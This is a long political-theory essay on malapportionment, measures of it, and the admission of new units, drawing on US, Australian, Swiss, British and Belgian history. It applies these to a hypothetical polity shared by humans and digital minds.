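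A constitution could ban parties from binding members of the human chamber, or it could put the most important questions directly to human voters. Those voters might resist a change that their parties supported, as voters in three Australian states did in 1977. Independent members would be harder for a party to control but might be easier to buy. Lee's reasoning about small states applies much more strongly here, because paying $1,000 to each of 8 billion humans would cost each of 8 trillion digital minds only $1. Humans might live very comfortably on such payments while their representatives gave up powers that they could not get back.

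The power to refuse a budget would make the human chamber especially valuable to digital parties. In 1975 an Australian party used a Senate majority of one to force out a government that still controlled the House. A digital party in opposition could do the same through a few human allies, even if the dispute had nothing to do with humans. Limiting the human chamber to a veto over matters that directly affect humans would give digital parties less reason to capture it, but would also take away the humans' best way to force a digital government to negotiate when it ignored them.

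## How unequal equal units can become

In 1790 Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware, and each state had two senators. In 2020 California had more than 68 times as many people as Wyoming, and each still had two. Political scientists use the term "malapportionment" for the gap between units' shares of seats and their shares of population. Anyone who defends equal units has to decide whether the case for them still holds when the gap is very large, as in the running example, where it would be a thousand to one.

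### Four measures

Suppose five states have populations of 1, 2, 2, 5 and 10 million, or 20 million in all. If each state has the same number of senators, each has 20 per cent of the seats, while their shares of the population are 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50 per cent.

The simplest measure divides the largest state's population by the smallest's, which gives 10 to 1. If each state has the same number of seats, a vote in the smallest state therefore weighs 10 times as much as a vote in the largest. This ratio ignores every state in between.

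Most comparative studies use an index that covers all the units. If *s* is a unit's share of seats and *p* its share of population, the index is

½ × the sum of |*s* − *p*| over all units.

The gaps in the example are 15, 10, 10, 5 and 30 points. They add up to 70, and half of that gives an index of 35 per cent, or 0.35. The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced seat twice, once in the state that has it and once in the state that should have it. An index of 0.35 means that 35 per cent of the seats would have to move to other states to match the population.

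Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and de Mouzon, Laurent and Le Breton (2022) adapt the curve behind it to political representation. For *n* units with populations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

the sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs ÷ (2 × *n*² × the average population),

where each pair counts in both orders. The sum here is 84 million and the average population 4 million, so the coefficient is 84 ÷ 200, or 0.42. It would be zero if all the states were the same size.

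The last measure is the smallest share of the population that can elect a majority of the chamber. The three smallest states have three fifths of the seats and 5 million people, so that share is 25 per cent. A candidate needs only half the votes in a state, so that majority might have the support of as little as 12.5 per cent of the population.

The same population change can affect these measures very differently. If half the people in the smallest state emigrated, the ratio would double to 20 to 1, but the index would rise only from 0.35 to 0.37. Cervas and Grofman (2020), in *Legal, Political Science, and Economics Approaches to Measuring Malapportionment*, compared such measures on American data from 1790 to 2010 and found that the choice of measure can dramatically change some conclusions about the Senate. They think no measure is best for every purpose, but recommend the smallest share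 of the population that can elect a majority because it is easy to explain and to compare between legislatures.

### How existing chambers rank

Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, calculated the half-sum index for 78 countries. They found that federalism and country size accounted for the differences between upper chambers. Argentina's Senate had the highest index, about 0.49, followed by Brazil (0.40), Bolivia and the Dominican Republic (both 0.38) and the United States (0.36). Switzerland scored 0.34 and Australia 0.30. These scores are about 25 years old.

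In *Engineered Majorities*, which she describes as an early version of her research, Moran (2022) ranked 49 upper chambers, about twice as many as the previous ranking. The US Senate again scored 36 per cent but came ninth. It ranked higher on other measures. For example, more than half of Americans live in the nine largest states, which have 18 per cent of the senators. Moran found only four countries where the majority in the largest states or regions had a smaller share of the seats. The lowest share was 12 per cent, in Indonesia.

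*Distorted Democracies* (Beramendi, Boix and colleagues, 2022) uses a smaller sample and reports an average index of 0.26 for the upper houses of 13 democracies, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and an average of 0.06 for the lower houses of 65. By this measure the US Senate is more unequal than most upper houses but not an extreme case.

### How the gap has grown

| Year | Largest to smallest state | Index | Gini coefficient | Smallest share that can elect a majority |
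|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.264 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 2010 | 66.1 to 1 | 0.361 | 0.50 | 17.8% |
| 2020 | 68.5 to 1 | 0.364 | 0.51 | 17.6% |
| 2025 | 66.8 to 1 | 0.365 | 0.51 | 17.5% |

The figures from 2010 onwards use Census Bureau counts and estimates published by the Rhode Island Department of Labor and Training (2026) and exclude the District of Columbia, which has no senators. The first row excludes Kentucky from Virginia's population because Kentucky became a separate state in 1792. Evans includes it, which raises the ratio to 13.9 to 1. Counting only free inhabitants lowers the ratio to about 9 to 1.

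The ratio is now five times what it was in 1790, but the index has risen by less than 40%. The ratio has fallen since 2020 because California lost about 180,000 people and Wyoming gained about 12,000. The other measures have hardly changed because Texas and Florida grew quickly.

The rise was also far from steady. In 1900 New York had 7.3 million people and Nevada, where the silver mines had declined, had 42,000, a ratio of 172 to 1. Most of the long-term rise in the Gini coefficients calculated by Evans came in the nineteenth century, when they reached about 0.5 as Congress admitted new states, despite a sharp drop when the southern states left. They have risen more slowly since, mainly because people moved from the countryside to cities.

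Orts (2019), in *Senate Democracy*, cites a projection that thirty senators will represent two thirds of Americans by 2040. That would be little change, since the fifteen largest states had 66.0 per cent of the population of all the states in 2010 and 66.3 per cent in 2025. He also cites a projection for 2100 in which Texas has 154 times as many people as Vermont. That would be more than double today's ratio between the largest and smallest states, though below the ratio in 1900. Forecasts so far ahead depend on migration, which can change abruptly. U.S. population growth slowed to 0.5 per cent in the year to July 2025 because of a historic fall in net immigration, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026).

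Representation in Australia's Senate is less unequal overall than it was in 1901, although Tasmania's advantage over New South Wales has nearly doubled. New South Wales had 7.9 times as many people as Tasmania in 1901 and about 14 times as many in 2021. Over the same period, the index for the six states fell from 0.34 to 0.30. The four smallest states, which can elect a majority of the state senators, went from 32 to 41 per cent of the population, as Queensland and Western Australia grew faster than the two largest states.

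Switzerland's cantons have become more unequal in population. In 1850 Bern had 32 times as many inhabitants as Uri, and each had one cantonal vote. Zurich now has nearly 50 times as many inhabitants per vote as Appenzell Innerrhoden, a half-canton. The smallest group of cantons able to block a constitutional amendment had about 21 per cent of the population in 1850 and 17.5 per cent in 2023.

### Whether the founders' reasons still hold

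One defence of the Senate is that the founders knowingly accepted its imbalance. They had heard Wilson's estimate of it, which the 1790 census confirmed, and Madison's warning that it would grow.

Later voters have made similar choices. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Woon (1999) point out in *Why Did a Majority of Californians Vote to Limit Their Own Power?* that by the early 1960s, 28 states apportioned one house by population and the other by geography. They call this "the people's choice" rather than an accident of history, since half of those states had it in their original constitutions and the rest added it by amendment.

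The opposing argument goes back to John Locke, who wrote in the late seventeenth century that representation can become "very unequal and disproportionate to the reasons it was at first established". He was referring to English towns that had lost nearly all their inhabitants but still sent members to Parliament. Orts applies Locke's argument to the Senate, arguing that the founders' reasons for equal votes justified only a certain amount of inequality, and that two centuries of migration have made it greater than those reasons can justify. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a senator from New York, said in 1995 that the Senate was beginning to resemble the House of Commons before its nineteenth-century reforms.

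Whether this works depends on the original reasons. If the states are parties to a compact, each is owed what it was promised, and Wyoming's claim is as good at 67 to 1 as Delaware's was at 13 to 1. If only individuals have claims, the Senate was already unjust in 1790. *The End of the Two-Senators-per-State Rule* (2018) takes roughly the second position and, like Dahl, denies that people in small states are a vulnerable minority.

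The degree of inequality matters most on the bargaining view, because the large states give up more for union as the inequality rises. It also matters to anyone who thinks, as defenders of the European Parliament's seat rules do, that a fair system must give some weight to units and some to people, because when the inequality is high enough, people in the largest unit have almost no weight in the chamber.

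Critics who take this view need to say how much inequality is too much, which is hard to do with these numbers. *Malapportionment* (Wodak 2025) reads the Supreme Court's rule of one person, one vote as requiring rough equality, which leaves room for judgments of degree. But 13 to 1 is not even roughly equal. The Court struck down Alabama's apportionment in 1964, when its worst disparity was 41 to 1, well below the Senate's today. A critic could instead use the share that can elect a majority, and say that 27 per cent was tolerable but 17.5 per cent is not. There may be no exact point at which the Senate became unfair, just as there is no exact point at which a town becomes a city. But most of the change had happened by 1900, so someone who thinks the Senate was fair then can't easily blame its present unfairness on growing inequality.

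*The Senate* (1997) proposes replacing unequal seats with seats proportional to population and requiring a supermajority to pass laws. This would protect any minority large enough to block a bill, wherever its members lived. It would do almost nothing for humans in the running example, who could block a bill on their own only if laws needed more than 99.9 per cent of the votes.

Digital minds could make Locke's problem arise within a few years. If humans and digital minds have equal numbers of seats, and there are *r* digital minds for every human, the index is

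½ − 1/(1 + *r*).

The index starts at zero if the populations start out equal. If the digital population then doubled every year, the index would reach 0.39 after three years, above the US Senate's present level, and 0.499 after ten. Nobody who signed such an agreement could claim to be surprised by the growth, but digital minds created in the tenth year would bear a far heavier burden than those who signed.

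The founders of a mixed polity could set a limit in advance, for example by letting the human chamber's veto lapse once there were a hundred digital minds for every human. This would answer Locke's complaint, since nobody would have to live under more inequality than the founders had judged acceptable. But it would also remove the protection at about the time humans began to need it. As a minority's share of the vote shrinks, the case for protecting it usually becomes stronger, and so does the objection from those who have less power because of the protection. Measuring malapportionment cannot determine which should prevail.

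### The measures applied to humans and digital minds

In the running example, humans are 0.1 per cent of the population and digital minds 99.9 per cent. The table compares the human half of a shared 1,000-seat chamber with a separate 500-seat chamber that only humans elect. Within each group, districts are assumed to have equal populations.

| | Half of a shared chamber | Separate human chamber |
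|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.499 | 0.999 |
| Weight of a human vote against a digital one | 1,000 to 1 | digital minds have no vote |
| Smallest share that can elect a majority | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Can united humans block any bill? | yes | yes |

The index for the half share is half the sum of (0.5 − 0.001) and (0.999 − 0.5), which is 0.499. In the separate chamber humans have all the seats, so both gaps are 0.999 and so is the index. By this measure the separate chamber is twice as unequal, but united humans have the same veto in either chamber, since they can deny a bill its majority.

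Power can also change sharply while the index hardly moves. With 499 of the 1,000 shared seats, humans could not stop a united digital majority. With 500 they could block any bill, and with 501 they could pass laws without any digital votes. The index rises only from 0.498 to 0.500 between 499 and 501 seats.

The score of 0.499 is nearly the same as the one Samuels and Snyder gave Argentina's Senate, but the two are hardly comparable because the index's maximum depends on the number of units. When *n* units have equal seats, the index cannot exceed 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.98 for fifty states and 0.5 for two units. With only two units, the ratio of vote weights is a better measure. If the digital population grew another thousandfold, a human vote would weigh a million times as much as a digital one, but the index would rise only from 0.499 to just under 0.5.

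The index also has the same value whichever side is over-represented. If every million copies shared one vote, humans would be 99.9 per cent of the electorate. Giving humans and digital minds half the seats each would again produce an index of 0.499, but now in favour of the digital minds. Finding out who benefits requires comparing the groups directly. *One Person, How Many Votes?* (Kennedy-Shaffer, 2025) finds that in the US Senate in 2020, an urban resident had about two thirds of the representation of a rural one, and Hispanic residents had about two thirds of the representation their share of the population would give them. The beneficiaries differ between countries. Beramendi and colleagues found that over-represented districts leaned left in almost half of the legislatures they studied, including those of Mexico and Peru, where the left is strong in thinly populated rural areas.

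The result also depends on which groups one counts. In the upper house of Bosnia and Herzegovina, Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs each choose a third of the members. Moran classes it as well apportioned because seats roughly follow the population of the territories that elect them. But Croats were only about 15 per cent of the population at the 2013 census, so by community they have about twice their share of seats. Similarly, a legislature whose districts all had the same population would show no malapportionment by territory, however its seats were divided between humans and digital minds.

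None of the four measures accounts for a chamber's powers. A human council would have an index of 0.999 even if it could only publish its objections. *Sizing Up the Senate* calls the US Senate "the most malapportioned legislature in the world", which the rankings do not support. But The American Prospect's review of the book adds that nearly every other country with two chambers has made the upper one weaker than the lower. An unequal chamber that can only delay a bill imposes much less on the majority than one that can block it.

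## Who counts as a unit, and what happens when new units join

Article V guarantees Delaware as many senators as any other state but does not limit the number of states. Delaware had two of the 26 seats in the original Senate, or 7.7 per cent, and has two of 100 today. The admission of new states has therefore reduced its share by nearly three quarters without taking away any of its constitutional rights.

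Congress can admit a state by an ordinary law, and it needs an existing state's consent only if the new state would take some of that state's territory. *Congress and the Territorial Expansion of the United States* (McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal 1999) compares admission to a firm taking on a partner, which shrinks every existing partner's share but may raise the firm's profits. The paper argues that members of Congress have judged applicants mainly by which side each would strengthen in the disputes of the day.

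### Free and slave states

When Alabama joined in December 1819, the Union had eleven free states and eleven slave states. The slave states never had a majority in the House, so they relied on the Senate to stop laws against slavery. Missouri had applied in 1818 to join as a slave state, and no free territory had enough settlers to join alongside it.

In February 1819 the House voted 87 to 76 to stop people from bringing more slaves into Missouri, and 82 to 78 to free children born into slavery there once they turned 25. The Senate rejected both measures, with five northerners joining a united South. Congress reached the Missouri Compromise the following year. Maine separated from Massachusetts and joined as a free state, and Missouri joined with slavery in 1821. Elsewhere in the Louisiana Purchase, the land bought from France in 1803, Congress banned slavery north of Missouri's southern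 border at latitude 36°30′.

| Year | Latest states to join | Free states | Slave states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1819 | Alabama | 11 | 11 |
| 1821 | Maine, Missouri | 12 | 12 |
| 1837 | Arkansas, Michigan | 13 | 13 |
| 1845 | Florida, Texas | 13 | 15 |
| 1848 | Iowa, Wisconsin | 15 | 15 |
| 1850 | California | 16 | 15 |
| 1859 | Minnesota, Oregon | 18 | 15 |

No law required this balance, and the terms of 1820 made it hard to keep, because most of the land left for new states lay north of the line. McCarty and colleagues conclude that the South gave up its long-term position to gain one state. The House approved the line by 134 votes to 42, with many southerners in favour. Settlers moved west slowly, so the disadvantage took decades to appear.

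Southern politicians tried to gain senators by dividing states. Texas joined in 1845 on terms that allowed it to split into as many as five states, which could have added eight senators. But Texas had to agree, and many Texans feared that the state's southwest, where there were few slaves, would become a free state on their border. The House voted 121 to 75 against letting Florida split into two states later.

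The gold rush then filled California with settlers who did not hold slaves, and California applied to join as a free state. Calhoun opposed its admission in his last speech, on 4 March 1850, and died later that month. According to the Library of Congress's *Compromise of 1850*, he was too ill to deliver the speech and watched James Mason of Virginia read it for him.

In Teaching American History's *Speech against Clay’s Compromise Measures*, Calhoun predicts twenty northern states and fourteen southern ones by the end of the decade, with Delaware neutral. The North would then have 40 senators to the South's 28. Calhoun granted that the South could not have complained if time alone had destroyed the old equilibrium, but he blamed federal legislation. In *Calhoun Speech Opposing Clay’s Compromise Proposals*, he names the 1787 ban on slavery north of the Ohio River, the Missouri Compromise and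 the exclusion of slavery from Oregon. His complaint was weak because southern members had helped pass the Missouri Compromise line.

Calhoun called California "the test question" and demanded a constitutional amendment that would restore the South's power to protect itself. He did not describe the amendment, but in a book published after his death he suggested two presidents, one from each section, who would both have to approve every law. The South would then have kept a veto no matter how many free states joined.

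Congress admitted California in September 1850 without a slave state to match it. The slave states still held half the seats in the Senate, but the bill passed there 34 to 18 because six of their senators voted for it and others were absent. The political scientist Barry Weingast has argued that this broke a commitment between North and South and led to the Civil War. McCarty and colleagues reply that the balance was never a reliable commitment, because settlers largely determined where new states would form. They add that the South did little to resist the admission of Minnesota and Oregon.

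Article V's guarantee of equal representation in the Senate could not help the slave states, since each still had two senators. The fifteen slave states could still have blocked an amendment to abolish slavery until the Union had sixty members, because ratification takes three quarters of the states. But they could no longer count on the Senate to stop ordinary laws, including laws that admitted more free states. It was good that slaveholders lost this protection, but a minority with a just cause could lose it the same way.

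### New states as a party strategy

Republicans admitted new states to strengthen their hold on the Senate during and after the Civil War. Stewart and Weingast (1992), in *Stacking the Senate, Changing the Nation*, estimate that Nevada had between 21,000 and 26,000 people when it joined in 1864. A House seat then represented about 127,000. Senator Benjamin Wade had predicted in 1863 that Nevada would have more than 150,000 people within a year, but it did not reach that number until 1950.

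In 1888 the Republicans won the presidency and both houses. The outgoing Congress then agreed to admit North Dakota, South Dakota, Washington and Montana. Democrats expected to win only Montana but saw that the incoming Republicans would admit the others anyway. Idaho and Wyoming followed in 1890 on party-line votes. The six states had about 1.1 million people when they joined, less than 2 per cent of the US population, and elected 12 of the 88 senators, nearly 14 per cent. Dividing Dakota Territory, which had half a million people, into two states added two of those seats.

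The strategy only partly worked. McCarty and colleagues find that Republicans from the new states supported high tariffs about as often as other Republicans, but supported the party's tight monetary policy far less. Forecasts for the last two states, Alaska and Hawaii, were less accurate still. Politicians expected Alaska to favour Democrats and Hawaii to favour Republicans, but the opposite happened, according to WTOP News' *Should DC lump its statehood effort with Puerto Rico’s?* (2026).

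The same calculation affects Washington, D.C., which has no voting member in either house. It has about 700,000 residents, more than Wyoming or Vermont. The House passed a statehood bill in 2020 and again in 2021, by 216 votes to 208 in 2021, according to TRT World's *Advocates for DC statehood keep pushing despite dim odds*. Republicans called the bill a power play and denied that Congress could change the District's status by ordinary law. The Senate has never voted on the bill.

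Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Truthout's *Midterms May Have Cleared Path to DC Statehood* (2026) reports that they will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Their Senate majority will be short of the 60 votes usually needed to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that stalled the DC statehood bill in 2021. President Trump also opposes statehood, so supporters are aiming for 2029 or 2030. The District's incoming delegate, Robert White, says in Associated Press' *First new DC delegate since 1991 hopes that Democratic victories mean statehood* that two more senators would be "a game changer" for Democrats.

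Nearly 59 per cent of voters in Puerto Rico chose statehood in 2024. One of D.C.'s elected advocates for statehood has suggested that Congress admit the two together, as it has often done with pairs of states. But Maine and Missouri worked as a pair because each side gained a state, while most politicians expect both D.C. and Puerto Rico to elect Democrats.

D.C.'s residents have a strong claim as individuals to a vote in Congress. Granting it would change little in a chamber based on population, because they are about 0.2 per cent of Americans. As a state, however, D.C. would have two of 102 senators, or almost 2 per cent, enough to decide who controls a closely divided Senate. Equal-unit representation therefore gives a party a reason to oppose their claim regardless of its merits.

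### Equal footing and compact theory

Congress may refuse to admit a territory, but it can't admit one as a lesser kind of state. The act under which Oklahoma joined required the state to keep its capital in Guthrie until 1913. Oklahoma's constitutional convention accepted the terms in an "ordinance irrevocable", which voters ratified. In 1910 the legislature moved the capital to Oklahoma City anyway, and property owners in Guthrie sued.

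The state won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Coyle v. Smith* (1911). Justice Horace Lurton reasoned that Congress can admit states only into the existing Union, whose members are "equal in power, dignity and authority". Lawyers call this the equal-footing doctrine. Congress can insist that a territory change its constitution before it joins, but the new state can change it back. When President Taft objected to a clause in Arizona's constitution that let voters remove judges, Arizona deleted it, joined in February 1912 and restored it that November.

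*Coyle* concerned the powers of state governments, while Article I separately gives every state two senators. Together, these rules give Wyoming the same standing as Delaware. This is a problem for compact theory because 37 of the 50 states were not founders, and few of those had ever been independent. If equal weight belongs to peoples who governed themselves and bargained for it, Congress should not be able to create new peoples who are entitled to it.

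A compact theorist can reply that admission is itself an agreement. Congress offers terms, and the people of the territory are free to refuse them. Colorado's voters rejected a proposed state constitution in 1864, and Colorado did not become a state until 1876. Arizona's voters rejected a plan to join the Union as a single state with New Mexico. A lawyer who signs an existing partnership agreement can have the same rights as the partners who wrote it, and perhaps the same is true of a state that accepts the Constitution.

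Guthrie's lawyers made a similar argument when they called Oklahoma's terms a compact between "high contracting parties". The U.S. Supreme Court answered that when a condition of admission binds a state, it does so because Congress already has power over the subject, and the state's agreement adds nothing. This defeats the idea that each state has its own contract with Congress, but is compatible with the idea that new states join the original compact on its existing terms, including equal votes.

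The reply is weaker on the consent of existing members. Every EU country must ratify the accession of a new one, but a majority in Congress can add a state over Delaware's objection. Compact theorists have to say that Delaware consented in advance by ratifying a constitution that lets Congress admit states. That is reasonable, but it means the compact guaranteed Delaware equality with the other states, not a fixed share of the Senate. The new members' consent is also open to doubt, because a territory that refused the terms remained under a Congress in which it had no vote.

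### Australia's Original States and the new canton of Jura

Australia's founders guaranteed equal numbers of senators only to their own colonies, which the Constitution calls "Original States". Section 121 lets Parliament admit new states on whatever terms it chooses, including how many senators they get. No new state has joined, and voters in the Northern Territory narrowly rejected statehood in 1998.

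Parliament may also decide how much representation to give the territories. It gave the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory two senators each, first elected in 1975. State governments challenged the law, fearing that Parliament could add enough territorial senators to outnumber theirs, but the High Court upheld it by four votes to three. The Constitution sets no express limit on the number of territorial senators, so the original states depend partly on Parliament's restraint.

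The Australian Capital Territory has more than four fifths as many people as Tasmania but only a sixth as many senators. A strict compact theorist can accept this, because Tasmania made the original bargain and Canberra did not yet exist. The difference is hard to explain to someone who lives in Canberra now, because no living Tasmanian took part in the bargain either.

In Switzerland, existing cantons must approve a new one. The Jura was a French-speaking, largely Catholic part of Bern, a mostly German-speaking and Protestant canton. Voters there voted in 1974 to form a separate canton, though the southern districts decided the next year to stay with Bern. The change required a constitutional amendment, which won about 82 per cent of the national vote and a majority in every canton in September 1978. Jura received a full cantonal vote, so each older full canton's share fell from one in 22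 to one in 23.

When Basel divided in 1833, by contrast, the Swiss made its two halves share one vote, so the other cantons lost no voting power.

### How many units digital minds would form

If humans are one unit, digital minds form *N* units, and every unit has the same number of seats, humans hold 1/(*N* + 1) of the seats.

| Digital units | Human share of seats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
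| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the 8 trillion digital minds of the running example get one unit for every 8 billion minds, so each unit is as large as humanity. Humans' share of power would then almost exactly match their share of the population, so equal-unit representation would give them no advantage.

The veto that comes with half the seats would disappear much sooner. Two digital units acting together would have two thirds of the seats and could pass any law that needed only a simple majority. If a law needed three quarters of the seats, the veto would end when the third digital unit joined, and if it needed nine tenths, the veto would end when the ninth joined.

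Some digital minds might have as little in common with one another as with humans. A defender of the human veto might answer that humans also disagree among themselves and would still have only one unit, but it would be hard to explain to a distinct group of a trillion digital minds why 8 billion humans form a unit and it does not. Dividing digital minds by manufacturer or data centre would be worse, because the owners could create new units whenever they wanted more seats. A minimum population would not help much, because even with a minimum of one million, 8 trillion digital minds could form 8 million units.

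Humans could respond by counting each of their roughly 200 countries as a unit. Digital minds would then want 200 units of their own, and both sides would have a reason to keep dividing their units to gain seats, as southern politicians had with Texas and Florida.

The human share of power therefore depends on who approves new units. If an ordinary legislative majority could do it, as in the United States, humans with half of one chamber could refuse, but only while they stayed united. A few human members who belonged to mixed parties might vote to admit a second digital unit, as six senators from slave states voted to admit California, and humans could not then reverse the decision by themselves. The European rule, which requires every existing member's consent, would be safer for humans if it left the decision to human voters, but it would also let them deny representation to any new group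 of digital minds, however good its claim. Under the Australian model, humans could be the original unit and the legislature could set the terms for later units, but a digital majority could make those terms as generous as it liked.

Basel's solution, in which a unit that divides must share its seats among its parts, would avoid most of this. Nine digital units would split half the chamber equally, and humans would keep the other half. The same rule could cover kinds of digital mind that did not exist at the founding. But each digital unit would have only a ninth of humanity's weight, so the units would no longer be equal. Swiss half-cantons are a modest precedent for unequal units, but none of Switzerland, the United States, Australia and the European Union guarantees any member a fixed share of seats or votes however many others join. To claim a permanent half, humans would have to show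 why all digital minds, including kinds not yet made, should count together as one unit.

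## How protected upper chambers lose power

Holding half the seats in a chamber gives little power if the chamber can no longer block anything. Upper chambers have lost power in several ways over the past century or so. Most of those chambers did not represent equal units. Britain's represented the aristocracy, and the government appointed the members of New Zealand's. Their history is still relevant to a human chamber because most of them could legally have refused the change that weakened or abolished them, but voted for it.

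### The veto of the House of Lords

Until 1911 the House of Lords could reject any bill. By convention it left taxation to the elected House of Commons, but in November 1909 its members, many of them large landowners, voted 350 to 75 against a budget that included new taxes on land. The Liberal government called an election, stayed in office with Irish and Labour support, and set out to end the veto.

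The Lords had to agree to weaken their own veto, but the government could put pressure on them. The monarch could create any number of new peers on the prime minister's advice, and George V privately promised to create several hundred if the Liberals won a second election. The Liberals stayed in power after the election of December 1910. The existing peers could now accept the bill or see it passed by new Liberal peers. The Lords passed the Parliament Act in August 1911 by 131 votes to 114, with 37 opposition peers voting in favour.

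The Parliament Act 1911 let the Commons pass tax and spending bills after a month without the Lords' consent, and most other bills after about two years. In 1949 the Commons cut the two years to one, using the 1911 Act to override the Lords' refusal. Supporters of fox hunting later argued that the Commons could not lawfully use its power to bypass the Lords to expand that same power. Nine judges unanimously rejected that argument in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005). A mixed constitution that let a digital chamber overrule a human one after a delay would need to forbid using that power to shorten the delay.

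Governments have changed the membership of the Lords separately from its powers. In 1999 Tony Blair's government removed most of the roughly 750 hereditary peers but let 92 stay temporarily to avoid a rebellion, according to Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*. The arrangement lasted more than a quarter of a century (Cowan, 2026, *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time*). A bill to end it received royal assent on 18 March 2026, according to the House of Lords Library, and the last hereditary members lost their seats at the end of April. Under another deal with the government, some of them would return as life peers. The 1999 concession secured the peers' cooperation at the time, but it did not bind a later government that had promised voters to end the arrangement.

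### Who chooses the members

The Seventeenth Amendment left every American state with two senators but took the choice of senators away from state legislatures. Legislatures had sometimes failed to agree on anyone, and Delaware, which had fought hard for its equal vote, had no senators from 1901 to 1903.

The House of Representatives first voted for direct election of senators in 1893, but the Senate ignored the proposal for years, so reformers worked through the states. Many states held popular votes for senator and pressed their legislators to appoint the winner, so more and more senators already owed their seats to voters. State legislatures also began calling for a constitutional convention, which two thirds of them can require. The Senate approved the amendment in 1911, and the states completed ratification in 1913. The amendment bound every state, including Utah, whose legislature had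 rejected it.

The Senate kept the same seats and powers, but state governments, which *The Federalist* had expected it to protect, no longer had any direct part in it.

A human chamber would be open to a similar change in its electorate. In the running example, a law might declare that emulations of human brains are human and may vote for the human chamber. If even 0.11 per cent of the 8 trillion digital minds qualified, the new voters would outnumber the 8 billion biological humans. Such a law might be just, but biological humans would lose their separate veto.

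### Abolition in New Zealand and Belgium

The government appointed members of New Zealand's Legislative Council for seven-year terms. Sidney Holland's National Party won the 1949 election with a promise to abolish the Council. Holland appointed enough new councillors, who became known as the suicide squad, to secure a majority for abolition, and the Council voted to abolish itself in 1950. Queensland's government had abolished its upper house the same way in the early 1920s, although voters had rejected abolition in a 1917 referendum.

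An elected human chamber would be harder to pack. Belgium offers a closer comparison because its Senate reserves a seat for a small group. The German-speaking Community, with about 80,000 people, chooses one of the 60 senators and has no guaranteed seat in the Chamber of Representatives. The Brussels Times reports that the Senate has not voted on laws or held the government to account since a 2014 reform. It still votes on constitutional amendments. Prime Minister Bart De Wever's coalition plans to abolish it from the next federal election, due in 2029.

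Belgium's parliament can amend only the constitutional articles that the previous parliament listed before the election. Istasse (2026) explains in *La suppression du Sénat ne nécessitera-t-elle vraiment que huit votes ?* that the list omitted several articles governing the Senate. It did include Article 195, which contains the amendment procedure. The coalition therefore proposed first adding a temporary clause to Article 195 that opens the missing articles to change, and then abolishing the Senate. Legal scholars have criticised this technique as contrary to the spirit of the procedure, though not formally unconstitutional. A coalition senator quoted in BX1's *Suppression du Sénat* called it inelegant but entirely legal and noted that parliament had used it in 2011.

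The first step needed two thirds of the votes in each house. In the Senate in April 2026, the mainstream parties had 28 of the 29 votes needed, so the measure passed only with help from the far-right Vlaams Belang, according to BX1. The German-speaking senator voted against it. The Chamber approved the same step in July by 96 votes to 16, with 10 abstentions, according to BX1's *La Chambre approuve la révision de l’article 195 de la Constitution*.

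De Wever has promised to find another way to represent the German speakers, but only after the Senate's abolition is settled. He told senators that working out the alternatives first would make abolition unachievable. That order is bad for the German speakers, because they would give up a legal guarantee in return for a promise. Their single senator could not have stopped the plan. Any leverage they have comes from two French-speaking coalition parties, which have made guaranteed representation for German speakers a condition of their support in the remaining votes.

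Those votes may not happen soon. De Wever said on 23 November that his government would end if it could not agree on a budget by 31 December, according to Boursorama's *Impasse budgétaire en Belgique* (2026).

### Ways round Article V

The American guarantee is much stronger than the Belgian one because no amendment may take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Lawyers have suggested several ways to get around this rule.

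One way to end equal representation in the U.S. Senate is to amend the Constitution twice. Three quarters of the states could ratify one amendment deleting the proviso that protects equal representation and a second allotting senators by population, since the proviso does not expressly forbid its own deletion. One objection is that nobody would write a guarantee that was so easy to avoid, so the ban must cover the first step too. British judges considered a similar question in *Jackson*. The Parliament Act 1911 does not let the Commons override the Lords to extend a parliament beyond five years. Lord Bingham thought the Commons could use the Act to delete this exception and then extend the parliament, but several of his colleagues thought the exception must also rule out doing it in two steps. Their reading is better if the purpose of a guarantee matters. Belgium's parliament has nevertheless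 just changed its amendment procedure to get around a limit on what it could amend.

Another method would keep the states' votes equal but reduce the Senate's power. An amendment could limit the Senate to delaying bills, as the Parliament Act did to the Lords. Each state would keep its equal suffrage, so this fits the wording of Article V better than the two-step method does. A similar clause for humans would have to protect the human chamber's powers as well as its seats.

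Both methods still require ratification by 38 states, so any thirteen can block an amendment. The thirteen smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population. There are enough small states to protect themselves for now, even without the proviso. Humans would have no such allies, so the amendment rule itself would have to require their consent.

Orts argues in *Senate Democracy* that Article V restricts only amendments, and that Congress could instead reallocate senators by ordinary law under its power to protect voting rights. But such a law would have to pass the Senate, and courts would probably not let it override Article I, which gives each state two senators.

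Supporters of change could instead create more states. *Pack the Union*, an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2020, proposed admitting each of the 127 neighbourhoods of Washington, D.C., as a state, then amending the Constitution to transfer the Senate's powers to a body that represents citizens equally. With 177 states in total, the new ones would need only six of the old fifty to ratify an amendment. The plan would follow the wording of Article V exactly, but no party has adopted it.

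### The empty seats of 1866

Congress once kept states out of the Senate by refusing to admit their senators. Men elected by the former Confederate states arrived in December 1865, and both houses turned them away. In June 1866 the Senate voted 33 to 11 to approve the Fourteenth Amendment, which made everyone born in the country a citizen and promised equal protection of the laws. The eleven excluded states were entitled to 22 senators. If all 22 had voted no, the result would have been 33 to 33, short of the two thirds required.

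President Andrew Johnson complained that eleven of the 36 states had no voice in Congress's decision to propose the Fourteenth Amendment. In 1867 Congress made ratifying it a condition of readmission for the ten states still excluded. Georgia asked the Supreme Court to intervene, but the Court declined because it considered the dispute political.

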